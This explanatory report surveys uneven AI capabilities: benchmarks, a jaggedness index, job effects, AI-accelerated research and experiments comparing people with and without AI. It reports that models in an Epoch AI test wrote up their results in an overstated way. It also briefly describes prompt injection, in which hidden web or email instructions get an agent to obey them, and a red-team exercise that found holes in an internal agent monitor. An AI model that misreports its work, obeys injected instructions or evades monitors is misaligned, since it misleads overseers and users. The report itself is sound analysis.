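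Researchers could test the narrower version by scoring successive models on the essential tasks of many occupations and then following pay, hiring and vacancies in each. If this version is right, pay should hold up or rise while AI still fails at one essential task, and employment should drop soon after AI masters the last one. Steady job losses in occupations where AI still fails at an essential task would count against it. The comparison would have to match occupations by how strongly demand responds to lower prices, because otherwise differences in demand, such as those between legal work and calculators, would be mistaken for effects of AI's abilities. Gans lists other data that payroll records lack, including how workers divide their time before and after adoption and how good their remaining work is.

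A sudden effect would prove little by itself. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms gain most when AI can handle several neighbouring steps in a row, so better AI may save little until it passes a threshold and firms reorganise the work. *Workflows and Automation* describes a similar pattern with a different cause. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the rest, and automating the first few tasks in such a cluster has little or no effect on output. An uneven system could thus leave employment unchanged for years and then change it quickly. A labour ministry that took the years of stable employment as proof that AI complements workers could be badly unprepared.

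### When AI speeds up research

The ceiling of 1/(1 − s) assumes that the weak links are fixed, but research can remove them. If AI speeds up half the work of running a hospital, the hospital's output can at most double, once. Speeding up half the work of robotics research can also at most double its pace, but the faster pace continues year after year and shrinks 1 − s in every industry that uses robots.

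Jones and Tonetti build this feedback into their forecasts, where automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They summarise its strength in a single number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. At the speed of the whole private economy, with people improving by 0.5% a year and machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks, Φ comes out close to 1. At the speed of the computer industry it is about 2. Their precise value for the first case is 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year after a very long transition, and a value of 0.90 would imply 9%. Nobody can measure automation well enough to tell those two apart, so the long-run forecasts deserve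 little weight in a budget.

Research also has weak links. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. AI already does some of the work in AI research, and Morris and colleagues expect the gain there to depend on whether the system is strongest at the tasks that limit progress. Earlier work found that engineering is a bottleneck in much of this research, so a system that codes very well but has few original ideas could still speed it up considerably. Better scheduling of experiments could also get more research out of the same computers.

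Weak links also attract effort because they are scarce and expensive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that, when tasks depend on one another, the economy eventually becomes fully automated if machines' productivity at every task grows without limit as data accumulate. In the model, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Such unlimited growth is hard to achieve in work that leaves few records, like the university finance job.

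## Tests that measure a profile instead of a score

Whether a job still contains a weak link depends on which of its tasks AI does badly, and an average score doesn't show which ones those are. Morris and colleagues propose a capability profile that would show this by giving AI a z-score relative to people on each task in a list. They also suggest a single number for how uneven the profile is. Choosing the tasks and calculating that number are both harder than they look.

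### What goes on the list

The list could consist of cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard scheme in psychology, has ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on the summary sheet that developers publish with a model. But researchers have not yet shown that a system with a high memory score will do well at jobs for which people need a good memory. The scheme also leaves out abilities that people lack.

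A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier for a buyer to use, and many existing tests measure skills. But it is hard to decide how many skills to include. An American government database contains 232 work activities and its European counterpart about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection is somewhat arbitrary. The skills that matter may also change as AI changes schools and jobs.

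Morris and colleagues' remaining option, deployed impacts, starts from records of what people use AI for. These records are close to what a ministry wants to know, but they lag behind what AI can do. If AI became good at finding flaws in banking software, the ability would appear in usage records only after people had begun to use it, possibly for theft.

### One number for unevenness

The summary number is the jaggedness index, J. Before calculating it, Morris and colleagues clip each z-score at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

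z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks on the list, where m is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − m)² ]

J is 0 for a perfectly smooth system, and it cannot exceed C.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles. The mean is about 0.49 and each score is about 1.5 away from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a mean of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. By this measure the newer model is smoother, mainly because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

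With only two tasks, J is half the gap between their scores, and that gap can narrow because the model gets worse at its stronger task. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score had dropped to 0.80 while its puzzle score stayed the same, J would also have been 0.91. Morris and colleagues report the mean next to J, which would show the decline.

On a longer list of tasks, J can obscure the ability a regulator is looking for. A system that matches the average person on 19 tasks and scores 3 on the twentieth, writing malicious software, has a J of 0.65. A system that scores 0.7 on ten tasks and −0.7 on the other ten has a J of 0.70. The second system therefore ranks as more uneven, though only the first has an ability that could worry a regulator.

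Clipping scores at 3 makes this worse. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores above 3. A system slightly better than that person and a system far beyond any human expert both receive a 3. If the malicious-software score rises from 3 to 12 in the next version, J stays at 0.65, even though Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J may give early warning of safety problems. Clipping is useful because one enormous score would otherwise dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. The simplest fix is to clip scores only when calculating the index and print the raw scores in the profile.

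Tests have ceilings too. The mathematics contest has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50, and full marks on the puzzles give 1.57. Any system with full marks on both has a J of 0.47, even one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. As models approach full marks, J on these two tests moves toward 0.47, regardless of changes in abilities that the tests cannot measure.

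Morris and colleagues recommend that regulators watch the general floor as well as the peaks, rather than J alone. Planning a serious attack takes reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together, so they expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely. They also suspect that a very uneven system is less likely to escape human control, because it needs people to make up for its weaknesses. These are hypotheses, and the paper's only measurements are the four scores above.

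### Other ways to draw a profile

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of AI capability indicators in 2025. They rate AI on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, including language, vision, social interaction and handling objects. The first edition put the best systems at level two or three in every area. A minister can understand these ratings at a glance, unlike a table of z-scores. But level five means full human ability, so the scale can't show when a system is far better than people.

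Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. The ten separate scores are informative, but a system that cannot remember anything from last week loses the same ten points from its total as one that cannot hear at all.

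Lexin Zhou and colleagues first rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Since the scales describe tasks, an organisation can rate its own work in the same way and estimate how well the system would do on it before testing it. This scheme comes closer than the others to measuring local reliability.

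Official reports mostly use words, not numbers, to describe how uneven AI capabilities are. According to Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls capabilities "jagged" and says leading systems excel in difficult domains but still fail at some forms of counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors in long tasks. Xavier concludes that public bodies cannot treat excellent test results as proof of reliability.

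### Easy questions, asked many times

In November, a team at Google published a test aimed at these weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

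The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would give sixteen correct answers in a row for only 61% of families. The best models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A user who asks a question twice and compares the answers will catch many of the inconsistent errors but few of the consistent ones.

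Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one set of four related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that question and 11 in total on the other three. A hospital that bought a second company's system to check the first would get less protection than it expected.

Mistakes of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Since 58% of the questions include an image, the models got these wrong at least twice as often as text-only questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on images and worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve.

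The design exaggerates this contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they tried it on had failed it and at least three of four people had solved the original. Because the test consists of questions that at least one model was already known to get wrong, its error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But most of the models evaluated came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team didn't pick questions to defeat those models in particular.

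One person working alone answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Although the results show that the best models are less consistent than their averages suggest, the team never tested people on repeated tries or on the variants, so it is unknown whether those models are less consistent than people.

Other tests support the finding about vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) aims to establish, independently of model performance, that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions, and it still finds consistent weaknesses in the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much larger gap on tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 questions, while three people averaged 96.1%. Models several releases newer than GPT-5.5 have come out since, so this result is not a reliable measure of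 the gap in December.

### Guessing, robots and office documents

A weak spot does less damage when the system declines to answer questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The company's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

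The rate does not depend on how much a model knows, so a buyer needs both figures. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 45% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. On that index the first model would score 36 and the second 43. The first would still be the better choice for a pub quiz, where wrong guesses usually aren't penalized, but the second would be better for a pharmacy, where they can cause harm.

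Guessing has little effect on the company's headline score, the Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, it gave factual accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong guesses 5%, so a ten-point rise in a model's guessing rate would lower its score by about half a point. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra did. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the older model's guessing rate at 51% in September, on an earlier set of questions, so there is no sign that the higher score came with less guessing.

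Artificial Analysis' robot test is a good example of a profile that an average hides. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. A model gets five practice attempts at each task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then makes ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

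Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks that it completed every time: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting parts on a conveyor line, and walking to a goal. No model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The 61% figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of the chance that a model will load a dishwasher successfully.

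A model's profile also depends on how engineers connect it to a robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Morris and colleagues had already suggested profiling whole systems, including their tools, as well as models alone.

Scores on tests of office work depend heavily on the pass rule. GDP.pdf, from the company that made GDP.xlsx, has tasks on 100 long documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, about 13 per task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. If the model were equally likely to meet each criterion, independently of the others, that score would imply a success rate of about 92% per criterion. On the same assumptions, Gemini 4 Argon's 38.3% on GDP.xlsx in November, with about 11 criteria per task, also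 implies about 92%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. A system can meet most of a client's requirements and still produce a flawed document about two times out of three. Whether that is poor work depends on how long a colleague needs to find the flaw.

### Do scores rise together?

The best evidence for treating capability as one quantity is that models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

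Researchers can also use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Epoch AI found that one such sum captures about half the variation, with positive weights on all the main tests. Similarly, a single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's cognitive test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They found about 66% for 591 AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five tests.

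These estimates vary so much partly because the data differ. The *ADELE technical blog*, from Zhou's group, attributes this to changing populations of models and sets of tests too small and too similar to represent all cognitive tasks. The range of release dates also matters. In a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025, the new models will outscore the old ones on almost any test, so the tests will look closely related even if they have little in common. Among models of the same age, the agreement may be much weaker. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The later group has only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

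Two tests can also correlate strongly when models are much better at one than the other. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 at counting objects in pictures. The two tests rank the models identically, but all three models are still poor at counting. Unlike correlations, which compare models with one another, J and the z-scores compare them with people.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds results from nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same tests that models take. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The researchers therefore rated every person and model on four separate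 skills. This version predicted scores that were not used to fit it far better than a single index did. In most of their runs, the best models of August 2026 beat every human group on scientific knowledge but still trailed experts on the puzzles.

The four skills are less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, and the analysis produced a single set of skills only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, though in those runs the best models were still worse than the average person at the puzzles.

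The two leading models of November also rank differently from test to test:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (composite), rank | 2nd | 1st |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 answers in a family right | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| The same, vision families only | 90.2% | 62.4% |
| Simulated humanoid, successful attempts | 61 of 100 | 43 of 100 |

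An agency that needed to read thousands of scanned forms would choose badly if it relied on the composite score. General indices can also mislead about specialised models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field, and a narrow model for designing toxins would be such a case.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the shared dimension. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for separate abilities in a second, weaker component, on which Anthropic's models stood out at the time as good at long tasks with software and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives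 more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improvement in one field spread freely to the rest.

If one ability drives AI performance in every field, governments can treat a jump in the overall score as a reasonable warning even for fields that nobody has tested. If developers have to pay for improvement in each field separately, officials would learn more about which field AI will excel in next by finding out which fields developers are buying training data for.

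## Evidence on whether the weak spots last

A capability profile describes a system on the day of the test, but a rule based on it may stay in force for a decade. Suppose an exam board lets candidates sit a paper at home because chatbots cannot read its diagrams. The board will have to end the arrangement as soon as chatbots can read them, so it needs some idea whether that will take six months or ten years.

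### Two tests that models learned to pass

The weak spot with the clearest record is ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, and his colleagues presented a harder second version in *ARC-AGI-2*. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it, and eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Systems that run without an internet connection improved too. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on these puzzles rose from 24.03% last year to 91.25%.

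The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the fixed puzzles with small interactive worlds. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. At launch, people could solve every world, while the leading models scored under 1%. By 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test software, at a cost of $26,000. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

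Weaknesses in general probably last longer than these two did. ARC-AGI has prize money and a public ranking, so developers have strong reasons to work on it. They have less reason to fix a weakness that no prize covers, such as trouble reading a particular ministry's forms.

### Passing the test and losing the weakness

The 62.7% score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with an adapted harness.

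A regulator who wants to know what a developer's own product can do should use the higher figure, because the developer will sell the model with software that suits it. An agency that connects the model to its own ageing systems should expect a result closer to the lower figure. The gap also means that a weak spot can close without any change to the model, so a rule based on that weakness can lose its justification between two releases of the model.

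Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the result is a real advance. He was pleased that the model wrote itself a compact description of each world, including the lengths of its moving parts. He asks how robust the skill is, and expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended work.

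Programming gives some support to his suspicion. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. That is about as high as anyone can usefully measure, because tests of this kind contain some faulty questions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers SWE-Bench a reliable proxy for coding ability. Six months later, OpenAI published figures on its own research agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. The results concern different companies' models, but the later one shows how much difficult programming remains after a standard test stops being informative.

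Vision has improved but is still a weak spot. Toner points to 2024 models that answered about half of a test of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. Two years later, the best models get nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try, but misperceived images still cause most of the errors. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't contradict this, because the test's files store each puzzle as a grid of numbers, which a model can solve without interpreting a picture.

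### How quickly models manage longer tasks

A rule might also rely on AI being unable to finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. On 14 January, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. She withdrew the prediction in early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings she expected in a year had happened in a few weeks. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because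 METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An official who had seen AI manage three-minute tasks and expected a long wait before it managed half-hour ones would have been wrong.

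The pace of AI improvement is better established than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

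Task lengths measured in actual work are much shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap must come from differences in what counts as a task and as a success, so it doesn't mean that the benchmarks are wrong by a factor of 33. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which a fixed difference in definitions would not explain.

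### Four reasons for lasting unevenness

Toner accepts that AI keeps improving, and she thinks it may eventually do better than people at most things. Until then, she expects progress to stay uneven because of four features of the work itself.

**Some results are hard to check.** Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a reliable signal of success. Mathematics and code provide one, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Toner gives the example of planning a summer of camps for several children, which is not intellectually demanding but is very hard to score.

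The 2026 evidence largely supports her. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially while performance on tasks that need judgment lagged behind coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results.

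A weakness of this kind can end abruptly if someone invents an easy way to check the work. Lean provided one for proofs. Policymakers whose rules rely on AI being poor at some kind of judgment should therefore monitor whether anyone has found a way to grade that judgment.

**Some context is never written down.** Toner gives the example of her colleague's finance job at a university. She adds that a system built for one university's finance office would be of little use to another, so developers could not solve the problem once for everybody.

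The best model solved about seven in ten of the simulated workdays in *ORGWorld*, where agents could reach everything they needed through software. In real organisations they can reach less, and Naam's figures suggest that the difference is large even at AI companies, whose work consists mostly of code and documents. An organisation can reduce the difficulty by writing down its procedures and opening its systems to agents. Organisations will probably overcome this weakness at different times, so a national rule cannot assume that all of them are in the same position.

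**Some AI systems face opponents who want them to fail.** These include AI shop assistants on the open web and military systems, but not AI that scientists use in their own laboratory. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI agent obeys them. Toner says that models have become harder to trick, but that people who put in the effort still succeed.

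Developers can train a model until it passes a fixed exam, but attackers adapt to each new defence, so a model that resists every known attack may still fall to the next one. Evidence from 2026 is limited. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its account of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The exercise shows that a small team could find holes in a leading developer's defences within weeks, though one exercise can't establish whether defenders are gaining on attackers.

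**Some weak spots may last because the work is physical.** Toner notes that robots in some laboratories can already mix powders and measure the result. In her husband's chemistry laboratory, by contrast, researchers build a part, find that it doesn't quite work and build another. She doubts that an AI system without decades of such tinkering could give advice by video call as well as an experienced scientist, so the weakness may extend to work that looks purely mental.

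Artificial Analysis' humanoid test fits her distinction, since the best model was reliable on the conveyor line but every model struggled with laundry. The tasks were simulated, and models may do worse on real machines, which add wear and slippage. But a simulator can easily score thousands of attempts, which gives developers the clear signal that reinforcement learning needs. Physical tasks that engineers can simulate well may therefore become easy sooner than Toner's list implies.

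### If AI does the research

Many people expect the weak spots to be temporary. As Toner reports their argument, AI will be bad at some things only until it can do AI research, and then it will improve itself wherever it is weak. She allows that they may be right. Their case is stronger than a simple extrapolation because research can remove the causes of a weakness, for example by producing new ways to grade judgment or better simulators for robots.

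METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that neither 1.3 nor 3 times would surprise them. The estimate covers gains on well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability in the real world is uncertain. It is therefore narrower than AP's (2026) report that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

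The calculation uses Anthropic's version of a composite index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate depends on the analysis. The last column below converts each estimate into the time needed to close a weak spot that would have taken 18 months at the old pace, as ARC-AGI-2 did. The conversion assumes that the weak spot is of the kind these benchmarks measure.

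| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period | Months to close the weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 16 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 9 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 6 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding about 80% of the earlier pace.

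Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would slow the acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes this finding central to his view that AI could soon be improving itself with little human help, but he also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

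Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, though she did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator who relies on published assessments could thus learn of such a change several months late.

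Other evidence shows that AI still does much research work badly. METR itself found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Udinmwen reports from the November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

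Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. This is one task with a handful of models, and a better model could quickly overturn the result. Still, the result is awkward for both sides. Anyone can score a training method by running it, so Toner's point about verification does not fully explain the failure. But running it takes time and money, while Lean checks a proof cheaply. Models may need feedback that is fast and cheap as well as clear, and feedback in research at the largest scale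 is slow and expensive.

If that is right, automated research will first speed up progress on the weaknesses that benchmarks already measure. AI could become more uneven for a while, because work that nobody can score would improve more slowly. The prediction fails if AI starts to do well on open-ended research. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is automating more of the tasks that depend on judgment or only more of the engineering.

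### How long a rule can rely on a weakness

Rule-makers should plan on a weakness lasting about a year if a public test already measures it, and less if developers are competing over the score. Many laws take longer than that to pass. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in no more than half that time.

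Weakness to deliberate attack looks the most durable, because attackers adapt to every repair. Weakness in judgment whose results take years to appear, and in physical work that involves improvising in untidy places, looks the next most durable. Ignorance of unwritten context may last just as long in some organisations and vanish within months in others. This ranking gives no dates and rests on little more than a year of evidence since Toner's talk.

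The harm from wrongly predicting that a weakness will last depends on whether the weakness leads people to add a safeguard or omit one. Suppose a health ministry requires a radiologist to read every scan because AI misses some tumours. If AI stops missing them, the rule wastes the radiologist's time until someone repeals it. Now suppose a supplier of laboratory chemicals skips identity checks because AI is too poor at practical chemistry to help an amateur. When that weakness ends, the danger begins before anybody has reason to revisit the policy. A rule-maker can accept a doubtful forecast in the radiology case, but in the chemistry case should act as if the weakness had already gone.

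A routine check is enough for the exam board. Before each sitting, it can give the diagrams to the newest models, both in a plain chat window and in the developers' own software, and cancel the home exam if any model passes.

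## Experiments that compare people working with and without AI

The exam board only has to find out what the newest model can do by itself. But most rules about AI concern people who use it at work, and researchers can't tell from a model's own score whether those people will notice its mistakes. They can find out by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. Skill and enthusiasm then tend to be similar in both groups, so a clear difference in results most likely comes from the AI.

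### Consultants and a task beyond the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline, and was then randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write instructions for it.

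About half the consultants worked on developing a new shoe in 18 steps, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher on average. Those who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most.

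The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted it in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. Across both GPT-4 groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without AI.

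The training may have made people trust the model more, since the trained group also finished fastest, but the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The effect of AI on the writing is better established. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A partner who judged these reports by how well they argued would have had trouble spotting the wrong recommendations.

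Neither the 32% gain nor the 19-point loss describes current models. The loss also doesn't estimate how often AI misleads people, because the researchers used one hard task and chose it so that the model would fail. It does show that AI can make skilled people worse at a familiar kind of work, even when good results could help their careers. That finding is partly about people, so it may also hold for models newer than GPT-4. Newer models might well solve this case, though the low scores on *GDP.xlsx* suggest that they still miss decisive details outside the obvious table. Researchers could reuse the design by finding a task that a new model fails and randomly assigning people to work with or without that model.

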